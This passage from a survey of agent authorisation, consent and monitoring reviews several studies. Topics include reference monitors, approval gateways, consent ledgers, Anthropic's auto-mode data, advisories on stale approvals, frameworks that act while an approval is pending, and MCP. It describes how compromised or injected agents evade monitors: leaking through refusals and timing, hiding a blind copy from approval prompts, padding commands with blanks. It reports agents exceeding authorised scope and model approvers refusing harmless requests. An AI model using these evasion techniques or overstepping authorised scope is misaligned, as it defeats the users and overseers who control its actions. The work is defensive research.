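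| Defence | Secrets disclosed | Forbidden actions proposed | Average failure rate, including a third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 37.5% |
| Labels around untrusted text | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 43.8% |
| Remove records the user may not see | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 33.3% |
| Remove mentions of forbidden tools | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 6.2% |
| All of these, plus a filter for suspicious text | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0% |

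Removing other customers' records stopped every disclosure, but it looks nearly useless if judged only by the average. The average also makes removing mentions of forbidden tools look like an almost complete solution, even though this stopped no disclosures. The third test, which checked whether a document could make the model print a chosen phrase, produced only one failure across all the defences, so the average mostly reflects the action test.

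The two models were tiny by current standards, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models might well resist these attacks better. The zeros also follow almost directly from the design, since a model is very unlikely to repeat a random marker it has never seen. The useful result is the contrast between columns, which also supports testing a monitor's authorisation and visibility checks separately, so that good results on one can't hide poor results on the other.

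Labelling the untrusted text tripled the number of disclosures in this small test. The result does not show that labels generally increase disclosures, but it agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that written instructions do not reliably keep data from the wrong recipient.

### What a refusal reveals

Blocking a call can itself disclose information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to open a protected file. If the monitor returns "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists and send that fact to an outsider in an ordinary email. The email includes no text from the file, so a check on the message's contents or sources would find nothing wrong. A series of attempts could show which customers have sealed records, even if a single refusal may reveal little.

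Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor keeps a graph of calls, results and the links between them. When it refuses a call, it adds the refusal to the graph and links it to the agent's next call. The refusal may have influenced that call, but the monitor has no access to the model's internals to check, so it treats the refusal as the cause. It then blocks any call that has a link from a refusal in its history.

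In a test based on the file example, the monitor blocked the email, while a simpler version that only checked whether each value appeared in the agent's history let it through. Two other hand-written attacks, which did not depend on refusals, had the same outcome. The test covered only three scenarios, and no language model chose the actions, so it shows that the mechanism works as described but not how often it would interrupt harmless work.

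Taken literally, the published procedure could stop the agent for good after a single refusal, because it blocks the next call, records that block as a new refusal, and links it to the call after that. Chinaei accepts that the method will sometimes block harmless calls and can miss an attack that unfolds over several later steps, so the intended rule is probably narrower. Limiting the rule to calls that send information outside the organisation would be a reasonable start.

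Even a narrower rule has a drawback, because agents can use the reason for a refusal to correct a mistake, as they did in the FORGE tests. Some of that benefit is lost if the monitor withholds the reason or treats whatever follows the refusal as suspect.

One compromise is to give the reason for a refusal its own access permissions. If Ava may see the repair log, the monitor can show her that it blocked the message to Carla because the message contains part of that log. If she isn't allowed to know that a file exists, she and her agent should get the same reply as for a missing file. An administrator could still find the real reason in the monitor's log.

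### Signals that no check covers

Even if a monitor gives the same reply whether or not a file exists, anyone who can measure the delay can tell the difference if one reply takes longer. The monitor might answer immediately when the file is missing but spend half a second looking up permissions when it exists. Chinaei leaves timing out of scope, along with most inferences from what an agent chooses to do. Error messages from outside services can also leak information. For example, "This customer already has an account" reveals a fact about the customer, even if the monitor has blocked every direct way of asking.

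Ogundoyin and Ikram searched for some of these indirect leaks by checking whether a protected value could be worked out from text that did not disclose it, from two such channels together, or from the combined knowledge of two agents. A model flagged 550 possible cases among 179,098, and the researchers rejected all 550 after checking them by hand. They also compared runs that differed only in the protected value. At one point a simple classifier could tell the runs apart 56.6% of the time, but the software had always generated one version before the other, which could explain the difference.

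These results suggest that direct copying was the main problem in their scenarios. They don't show what a determined attacker could learn, because the study excluded recipients who pool what they know, comparisons between separate sessions, and any channel the researchers did not record. A visibility check would also miss the leak in Pandey and colleagues' scheduling example, because the recipient was allowed to see the slot the assistant offered.

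## Studies of how people approve agent actions

A monitor can look up who may act and who may read, but it has to ask people for approval and consent, usually by having them click on a prompt. The click is meaningful only if it applies to one specific action and the person read the prompt first.

### What one approval covers

Suppose Ava's agent asks her to approve sending Carla the repair extract, and Ava clicks yes. For the click to count as consent to one action, the record has to state the operation and every argument, who approved it, when the approval expires and how many times the agent may use it. If the record names only the mail tool, the agent can change the recipient after Ava has clicked. If it doesn't identify Ava, anyone who can type in the chat can answer for her. Without an expiry time, the approval may outlast her reasons for giving it, and without a limit on uses, the agent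 can send the extract twice.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for approving an agent's action. Taking control of the agent must not be enough to produce an approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes. The second condition comes from European payment rules, which tie the code a customer enters to the amount and payee on the screen, so that changing either invalidates the code.

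Their reference design, ASU (Agent Step-Up), is a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. When a call needs approval, the gateway puts it into a standard form, computes a digest of it and shows the call on the user's phone. The phone signs a message containing the digest with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the agent can't access. The gateway then runs its own stored copy of the call, and does so only once. If the agent later sends different arguments, the gateway rejects them.

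A user who ticks "allow similar" creates a standing grant for one tool in one session, with an expiry and a maximum number of uses. The grant still fixes most details. It can leave open an amount, up to a cap, and some free text, up to a set length, but never a recipient, account, file path or web address.

### Who writes the prompt

Approving an exact action doesn't protect the user if the approval prompt describes a different one. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' attacks, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and describes the email accurately except for leaving out the blind copy. If the agent writes the approval prompt, the user sees nothing to object to. If the prompt also appears in the agent's own chat, the agent may be able to answer it too.

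The ASU gateway writes the approval prompt from the call itself, so its title lists both recipients. The gateway puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. It also displays invisible characters, because an agent can push the harmful end of a command off the screen with thousands of blanks. It lists argument names in a separate section, because an agent could name an argument "Verified by client".

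Kodathala and colleagues tested the design with scripted approvers and language models, not people. In the scripted tests, an agent with approval for a whole session could always substitute new arguments or reuse the approval, while ASU stopped every such attempt. They also replayed 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, in which the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. When a scripted approver compared what it saw with the task, 54% of attacks succeeded if the agent wrote the prompt and 3% if the gateway did. A second scripted approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. With this approver, 54% of attacks succeeded whether the agent or the gateway wrote the prompt, but only 5% succeeded when the researchers removed the explanation from the gateway's prompt. Because the researchers chose how the approvers behave, these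 figures show the effect of believing the agent but don't measure how many people would believe it.

Fifteen current language models made unscripted decisions on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's prompt. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests with the gateway's prompt, and none with the agent's description. In most of those refusals, the models objected to dummy text in the message bodies. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

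Showing the approval prompt on a phone had no measurable benefit over showing a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine. The two did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and a difference in standing grants explained the other three. However, no test compromised the machine's display, which is the situation where a phone should help. Even with limits on the number of requests, flooding the approver with them still worked against a simulated person 45% to 60% of the time.

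The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols. The proof that nothing runs without the user's approval assumes that the user decides from the gateway's description of the call. It also assumes that the web page shows the same request that the phone signs, because the phone doesn't display the code it signs. Finding out whether users read the prompt would take experiments with people.

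### How carefully people read prompts

Few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, according to research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Phones later moved towards asking for permission when an app needed access, which gives the question some context but also interrupts users more often.

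Coding agents interrupt users far more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they don't approve everything, but people may reject a plan because they want different work done rather than because it looks dangerous.

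Users also reduce the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a language interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

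Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence about how much attention people pay to approval prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not why. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

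The testers were working in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them, and they may take more care with their own files. Anthropic was also making the case for a product. Still, more than four in five testers missed the dangerous command before they had much time to tire in the session, so they may already have been in the habit of approving commands carelessly, and fewer prompts alone would not have made them careful.

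Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This comparison is weaker because a model graded the harm and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes.

### Showing what an action completes

Even a careful reader can miss a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction because it contains the raw rows the agent copied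 several steps earlier.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger interface quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact call. Just above the buttons, it states the combined effect, which is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. Each such statement links to the recorded events behind it. The facts come from a monitor that tracks which files were derived from which others.

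The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
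| The user's instruction and a log of events as well | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The interfaces in the last two rows contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of stating the consequence. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The study therefore doesn't establish that showing consequences changes decisions. With either layout, participants approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps, which the interface was meant to expose.

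These participants were much more alert than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of unsafe requests with the plainest prompt, compared with 13.6%. The tasks differed, but reviewing requests was the whole job here and half of the requests were unsafe, which made it easier to stay alert than it is for someone who approves a hundred safe commands a day.

The monitor behind the interface may be more useful than the interface itself. In a separate test with two small models, the monitor blocked calls that it classified as breaking the instructions or could not classify. Agents caused unauthorised effects in 110 of 240 attack runs without blocking and 13 of 240 with it, while completed harmless runs fell from 214 to 206 of 240. When software can determine that an action breaks a clear instruction, there is little reason to leave the decision to a person who may approve it.

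### Rules that replace prompts

Another way to reduce prompting is to let users state what they permit and have software apply it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems that do this. They found 30 candidates by starting with influential papers and earlier surveys and following citations, repeating the search between April and early June 2026. They dropped nine that concerned language models without tools, applied one policy to every user, or described no concrete system. Eight of the 21 had passed peer review. They intended the search to be representative, not complete.

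Five of the systems predict a policy from the request or its context instead of asking the user for one. Six take instructions in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never"; one system does both. The rest use security labels, structured rules or, in one case, the user's own code. Twelve systems enforce the policy with ordinary code, and three of those also ask the user to decide during the task. In six others, a language model judges compliance or writes the enforcement code.

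No system in the review combined low user effort, a formally defined policy and deterministic enforcement, and none had verified its enforcement code. Agenra, which the review doesn't include, has since partly done so with its verified core. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial products, which mostly let users choose between getting frequent prompts and relying on a model's judgement that they could barely control.

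*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), which is also missing from the review, describes ConLeash, a system that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and turns the user's answer to each permission prompt into a rule. Suppose Ava's agent tries to email Carla a report from a repairs folder. ConLeash stops the call, and a language model classifies it by the data's source, destination and sensitivity, and by the type of operation. No rule covers the call yet, so ConLeash offers Ava several boundaries, such as letting the agent send Carla only this file or anything in the folder. She picks the folder. When the agent later emails Carla another file from it, ordinary code checks that the call is within the boundary and allows it without a prompt. ConLeash prompts Ava again if the file comes from elsewhere or the recipient is new.

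A call φ is inside an approved boundary φ′ only if it is within it on every dimension:

φ ⊑ φ′ ⇔ source ⊑ source′ ∧ destination ⊑ destination′ ∧ sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ ∧ effects ⊆ effects′

In ConLeash, permission to read a folder doesn't extend to deleting it. Permissions use broad categories such as "local files", so ConLeash adds narrower limits for the particular folder and recipient. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and no later approval overrides them. If the agent compresses a sensitive file, ConLeash treats the archive as sensitive too.

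Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls. It let through 98.3% of the calls inside a boundary and caught 99.4% of those it should have stopped. A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers derived the right answers by simulating the same consent process, so high scores were likely. They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which ConLeash detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings. An "always allow" setting for a whole tool detected none, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer stopped six. The reviewer looks for dangerous commands and has no record of the boundaries a user has accepted, so this test is weak evidence of how well it detects dangerous commands.

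In a study with 16 people, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. That choice applied only within a boundary in ConLeash, but to the whole tool with ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through under boundaries participants had already set. It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions they wrote, failing on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. But only three had said they read prompts carefully, and the new prompt ConLeash shows when a call crosses a boundary protects only people who read it.

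Checking a call against the rules takes 8.2 milliseconds, but classifying it takes the language model another 4.69 seconds unless the result is already stored. A more serious limitation for consent is that ConLeash can't express "allow for today", so Ava's boundary has no expiry, though a single approval should have one. The boundary also doesn't account for who influenced the call, so an injected instruction to send Carla the wrong report from the right folder would fall within it. This is a reason to keep a check like Conflux's as well.

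### When someone changes their mind

The monitor can honour a withdrawal of consent made before a message is sent by checking the consent record at the moment of sending, but users need a way to withdraw. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's review clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened.

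Consent is harder to withdraw after the agent has shared the data. Suppose Dina agrees to let Carla see her statement, the agent sends it, and Dina then changes her mind. ASU and ConLeash control what an agent does next, so neither can retrieve Carla's copy. The company can ask Carla to delete it and can stop using the copies it still controls, which may include a summary, a draft for another customer and a second agent's memory.

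With a provenance record like Conflux's, the monitor could find those copies and refuse to send them, but it would also block a long report that drew on one sentence of Dina's until someone rebuilt the report without that sentence. The company would have to decide whether her withdrawal covers a summary that no longer contains her words, and ideally tell her before she agrees. The consent prompt should also state that she can stop the message only before it is sent.

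The record itself contains personal information. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where 30 specialists discussed how logs detailed enough to trace an error can become a form of surveillance. Their suggested remedies include restricting who can read the logs and keeping routine data for less time than evidence of an incident. In Dina's case, a log could record that something derived from her statement went to Carla on a certain date, without storing the statement itself.

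### People who never see the prompt

In all of these experiments, the prompt went to the agent's user or a stand-in, never to a third person such as Dina.

Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating or correcting problems. Ava can stop the message and may understand it well, but she has no authority over Dina's statement. Dina does, but she can't use it unless the system contacts her.

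ASU's method could be extended to Dina. The gateway would send her a prompt showing the statement, the recipient and the expiry, and she would sign her answer with her own passkey. Her signature matters because Ava might wrongly tell the agent that Dina had agreed. Michael and Roesner found that only one of the 21 systems considered a malicious user in a setting with several users or agents.

Asking Dina for approval reveals that Carla is a customer who has had a fault, which Carla may not want known. Dina doesn't work for the company and may take days to reply, which holds up the task. If many customers' agents request her statements, she will soon approve the requests as automatically as anyone else. A boundary would help here as well. She could agree to release her statements about this repair to customers it affected, until the end of the year. She could only sensibly agree to this after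 being told what the statements would be used for.

### Which prompts to keep

The case for fewer approval prompts is strong for routine work. Anthropic's automatic reviewer was much better than its testers at spotting dangerous commands, and it didn't get worse as sessions went on. It uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to judge each command and, like Conflux, ignores the agent's explanations. Edits to files inside the project skip the review because the user can inspect and undo them with version control.

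In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

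Such a mistake cannot be corrected if the action is irreversible, which is the best argument for still asking a person. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, but its experiment suggests they may not do this well. The automatic reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those 116. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automatic reviewer alone.

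So the case for keeping these prompts depends on people paying more attention to a rare prompt than to a routine one. The rejected plans suggest that they might. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who grows less careful with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the last policy used actions it allowed without asking. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't show which is best.

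In a reasonable arrangement, software would block actions that break a clear rule, allow reversible actions inside a boundary the user has chosen, and prompt the user only for actions such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to new recipients. Each prompt would come from outside the agent and state the action's exact effect. None of these studies tested people who see such prompts only occasionally, in their own work and with something to lose. An experiment like Anthropic's, with the dangerous request as one of three prompts in a week instead of one of fifty in a session, would show whether people are more likely to read prompts when they are rare.

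## What audits of shipped agent software show

Software makers often publish an advisory when they fix a security flaw, describing the flaw and naming the fixed version. Unlike prototype tests, advisories record failures in products that people were using. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories about agent products that did something an approval had never covered or no longer covered.

### Seventeen repaired approvals

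The advisories concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; Claude Code; and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each one had to name a repaired version, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside the scope of that permission. The rules excluded errors in parsing commands, approvals that the agent had forged or given itself, and actions that ran without any approval. He also dropped four ambiguous advisories. A language-model agent applied the same rules to all 21 advisories, and its decisions matched his on 18.

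In 12 of the 17 cases, the product did something other than what the person had approved, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In one of these, the approval prompt left out some of a command's arguments, so the person approved less than the product ran. The repaired version displays the whole command.

In the other five, the approval remained valid after a fact it depended on had changed. One product ran an approved script even if somebody had rewritten it since the approval. The repaired version checks that the script still matches a snapshot taken for the approval. Ordinary software has had the same fault. Jenkins, a program that builds and tests code, had a flaw, repaired in 2024, that let a user rerun a script after an administrator had revoked its approval.

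Vendors classed four of these five as time-of-check to time-of-use problems, and none of the 12. Most of the 17 repairs check the action when it runs. That check can only compare the action with what the approval recorded, and some of these approvals recorded too little. Seven repairs recorded more in the approval or showed the approver more.

Each repair checks a single fact. Four of the five approvals that remained in force after the facts behind them changed were in OpenClaw. Its developers fixed them in four separate releases, one each for a rewritten script, a command name that had come to refer to a different program, a redirected working directory, and a policy that the operator had tightened. By Santos-Grueiro's count, 14 of the 17 repairs add a check that his own design always requires. The other three check facts that his monitor would check only if the policy's author had thought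 to include them, so it could have missed those failures too.

The 17 advisories cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counted the approvals that these products honoured correctly. Thirteen came from OpenClaw, which may have had more faults than the other two products, more people looking for them, or developers more willing to publish them. The advisories also leave out some failures. Santos-Grueiro found further authorisation problems during this work, but the reports to the maintainers remain private. A vendor may also find problems before release, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

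### What frameworks do with an approval

Many companies build agents on a framework, so a gap in the framework's approval step can recur in every product built on it. Santos-Grueiro inspected several frameworks to see what they check after a person approves a call.

LangChain's approval feature (version 1.4.4) matches each approval to a waiting tool call by its position in the list. The OpenHands SDK (version 1.47.0) runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rereads the approval policy or any outside record, such as a ticket, when the tool runs, so the call goes ahead even if the approver has changed their mind or the ticket has changed. This happened in experiments with LangChain.

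Whether this is a flaw depends on what the framework is supposed to guarantee. LangChain has a documented place where developers can add a check just before the tool runs, and Santos-Grueiro attached his own monitor there. But a developer who assumes the approval feature already makes this check will ship an agent that acts on old approvals.

Other products check more, but each check covers only part of the problem. Just before running a tool, OpenAI's Agents SDK (version 0.23.1) looks for a decision that matches both the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. This would catch a changed recipient, but not a ticket that changed after the approval. According to its documentation, Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when it opens the file. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not specify what a one-time approval covers.

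### Whether stopping an agent stops its actions

People expect an agent's actions to wait while they are asked for approval, and to stop when they cancel a run. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether this happens in six open-source frameworks. The main tests used no language model, only small workflows. Each had one control and one action that wrote to a log, so Khan could tell exactly when the action took effect.

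| What went wrong | Where it happened | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Another action in the same step took effect while an approval was pending | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | None of the frameworks that ask before acting |
| A finished action ran again when the agent resumed | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
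| An action took effect after the user had cancelled the run | All six, in at least one configuration | LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK, when the language could interrupt the tool |
| An action took effect despite a time limit | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework, CrewAI | LlamaIndex Workflows, OpenAI Agents SDK |

CrewAI is missing from the top row because it asks for human review only after a tool has run. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit of their own, so Khan used the programming language's. OpenAI's SDK won't set its time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which is sensible because the limit couldn't be enforced.

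The failure in the top row occurs because an agent can request several calls at once, and the framework pauses only the branch awaiting approval while the others continue. For example, an agent might propose closing a customer's account and send the customer a farewell message in the same step. If the manager then refuses to close the account, the message has already gone. LangGraph's documentation describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", which a reader could easily take to mean the whole run. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to decide whether the behaviour is a bug.

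Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval took effect before someone had decided, but all 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval did. A developer can therefore protect a risky action by placing the approval directly before it, but the approval won't hold back other actions that run at the same time.

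Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph, with the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. Each model attempted each of three tasks 100 times. The action took effect during the pause for approval in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The failure occurred whenever a model requested the consequential action together with another call. This rate is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks most likely to produce such requests and arranged the branches to cause it.

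In customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which Khan did not write, two models made 71 sets of requests that included an action needing approval. None combined such an action with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o requested two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 sets. When the task plainly called for two actions, such as deploying software and telling the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may differ, but the result suggests that whether a model requests actions together depends more on the task than on any caution in the model.

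A search of public issue trackers found 13 reports of related failures from users and maintainers. Six were about repeated actions, five about several approvals pending at once, and two about cancellation. None described an action taking effect while somebody was deciding whether to allow it. Khan points out that the person deciding might never learn that the action had taken effect, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

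Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must admit every action before it takes effect. It holds actions while a decision is pending, refuses those that a person has rejected, recognises repeats, and blocks further actions from a cancelled run. With SoundGate, no action got through early in any of the 1,200 runs, and each write in the τ-bench tasks took about a millisecond longer.

That protection depends on every action passing through the gate, which is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. The operating system can force network traffic through SoundGate, but the organisation has to close other routes itself for shared files and for messages between programs on the same machine. SoundGate also does not check whether the facts behind an approval are still true. It would hold a ticket update until somebody approved it, but would not detect a change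 to the ticket afterwards. OpenAI's SDK illustrates the difference between checking what an approval covers and holding actions while approval is pending. The version Santos-Grueiro inspected matches approvals to exact arguments, but in the earlier version Khan tested, a second action could go ahead while an approval was pending.

### What vendors document for each call

Amazon and Microsoft sell or publish layers outside the model that decide whether to allow each tool call. Their documentation is good evidence of what the products are designed to check, but not of how well they check it.

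AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes Cedar rules at the gateway that can depend on the user's role as well as their name. For example, a rule might let clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients. The guidance also lists runtime context, such as the time of day, among the things a rule can use, but AWS's separate description of its policy schema limits that context to a tool's input parameters. A rule about office hours therefore needs testing before a customer relies on it.

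Customers have to build human approval as a separate workflow. The agent pauses, the workflow sends a request by email or another notification, and the agent resumes when someone answers within a time limit. AWS recommends this for database writes, outgoing emails and payments. It does not state whether the answer is tied to the exact arguments, or what happens if the approver changes their mind before the tool runs.

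The gateway can also run in a log-only mode, which records what each rule would have decided without blocking any calls. AWS suggests starting in this mode and switching to enforcement once the decisions look right. This is sound practice, but a company using log-only mode can truthfully report that it checks every call even though it blocks none.

A Microsoft post, current as of April 2026, describes a similar layer called the Agent Governance Toolkit, which was then in public preview. Its rules, which customers can write in Cedar or two other formats, return "allow", "deny" or "require approval" for each call. The toolkit also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and inspects each tool's response before passing it to the agent.

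Microsoft's performance figures come from its own tests. It claims that typical rules add less than a millisecond to a call. In a test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, it reports a violation rate of 26.67% for a model with only written safety instructions, but it gives no matching figure for the toolkit. Microsoft's explanation implies that the rate represents 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts, but this is uncertain because 16 of all 60 would give the same percentage.

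Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit evaluates calls one at a time and does not yet detect when permitted calls combine into a harmful workflow. The project has since adopted a stricter approval design, which Santos-Grueiro lists among those closest to his own. Each approval covers one action, and the software checks the approval and uses it up in a single step. The application still has to check any facts outside the approval, such as the state of a ticket.

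### The division of duties in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) assigns the checks to different parties. Its *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, requires the server that provides a tool to control access, validate inputs and limit the rate of calls. The application on the user's side "should" ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that the user can spot data that ought not to be sent. The March 2025 revision, mirrored by uithub (2025), made the host, the application that contains the model, responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorisation decisions. The key principles in the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) require users to consent explicitly to data access.

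This division places each check with the component that can perform it, since the server has its own access rules and the host can show the user a prompt. But the specification's example of a tool call contains only the tool's name and arguments, so a server that received it could not determine whether the host had asked the user or whether the user had agreed. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a deployment may also involve several clients, servers and organisations, which makes it harder to establish who checked what.

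The July revision brings the protocol closer to checking each call. It removed sessions from MCP's web connection (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so a server can no longer use them to link requests. Each request now carries the client's identity (Model Context Protocol, release announcement, 2026). If a server needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, it gives the model an identifier to send back with later calls. The specification advises servers to treat this identifier as "a name, not a capability" and to check the caller's authority every time it appears. With Hardy's capabilities, by contrast, holding one was enough to use the file.

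That advice about identifiers is not binding, and the whole authorisation layer remains optional. A per-request check can also accept an access token that the user granted hours earlier, so removing sessions doesn't by itself prevent stale authority. The protocol doesn't confine a server to particular folders either. IntuitionLabs points out that Roots, MCP's mechanism for naming those folders, is only advisory and is being phased out. The operating system or the server has to enforce any such limit.

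### Separate records in a deployed system

Few published accounts describe a running system that keeps the different kinds of permission separate. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes one, although it is a draft by the system's own developer.

In AZOWL, a person or agent can ask another agent a question without creating any work. Delegating work is a separate operation that needs its own permission and creates a task. A runner, the program that carries out tasks on a particular machine, then claims the task and receives a lease. The lease shows that the runner holds the task but does not authorise any particular action. When the runner tries to use a protected tool, the system checks who is calling, whether the tool is permitted, whether the action belongs to the task, and whether the lease is current. Policy may also require a person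 to approve the exact action.

Suppose Ava has permission to delegate, and her agent asks a runner to deliver a report to Carla. The runner can be assigned the task but lack permission to use the mail tool. Even with that permission, it may need a manager to approve sending this report to this address.

The evidence from deployed systems is limited. In one case, a runner waited for a person's decision and then finished a report. In another, an audit registered sample tickets, but under an operator's authority rather than a runner's. The most detailed record is of a read operation, an inventory request that Hong traced from submission to a runner on a customer-type PC, and on to a receipt for eight assets. The stored results matched on both sides, and the central service confirmed the lease again at the end. Two earlier versions of the client had failed at the same job, one because of a model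 error and the other because the runner could not find its credentials. By default, a customer's PC runs in read-only mode with no tools allowed.

Hong tested protected writes, such as delivering a report or creating a ticket through a runner, in the laboratory with stand-ins for the outside services. When the delivery address changed after approval, AZOWL sent nothing and asked for approval again, but the test ended before anyone gave it. An application built on LangGraph with custom code for the same checks also sent nothing. Each system ran once in each of 14 conditions. The comparison shows that both designs can work and that a team can add these checks to a framework that lacks them, but it gives no reason to prefer AZOWL for safety.

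On its protected route, AZOWL checks an action before it happens, but its monitor on the agent's command line can flag some activity only afterwards. An organisation that needs a reference monitor would have to keep consequential actions off the command-line route.

### Comparing the products

The table shows when each product checks authorisation, visibility and consent. "Not documented" means neither the vendor's account nor Santos-Grueiro's inspection describes such a check, so the product may still have one. The table lists user approval under consent because it is the closest thing to consent that these products have.

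| Product | Authorisation | Visibility | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore gateway | Per call | Not documented | Approval per call, if the customer builds it |
| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | Per call | Not documented | Approval per call, if a rule requires it |
| MCP specification | Required of servers, with advice to recheck identifiers on every call | Not documented | Approval recommended for sensitive calls |
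| LangChain approval feature | Not rechecked when the tool runs | Not documented | Approval before the call, not reread when the tool runs |
| OpenHands SDK | Not rechecked when the tool runs | Not documented | One confirmation for all waiting actions |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Not documented | Not documented | Approval matched to the call and its arguments |
| AZOWL AgentOps | At task start for delegating work, then per call on protected routes | Not documented | Approval per action, if policy requires it |

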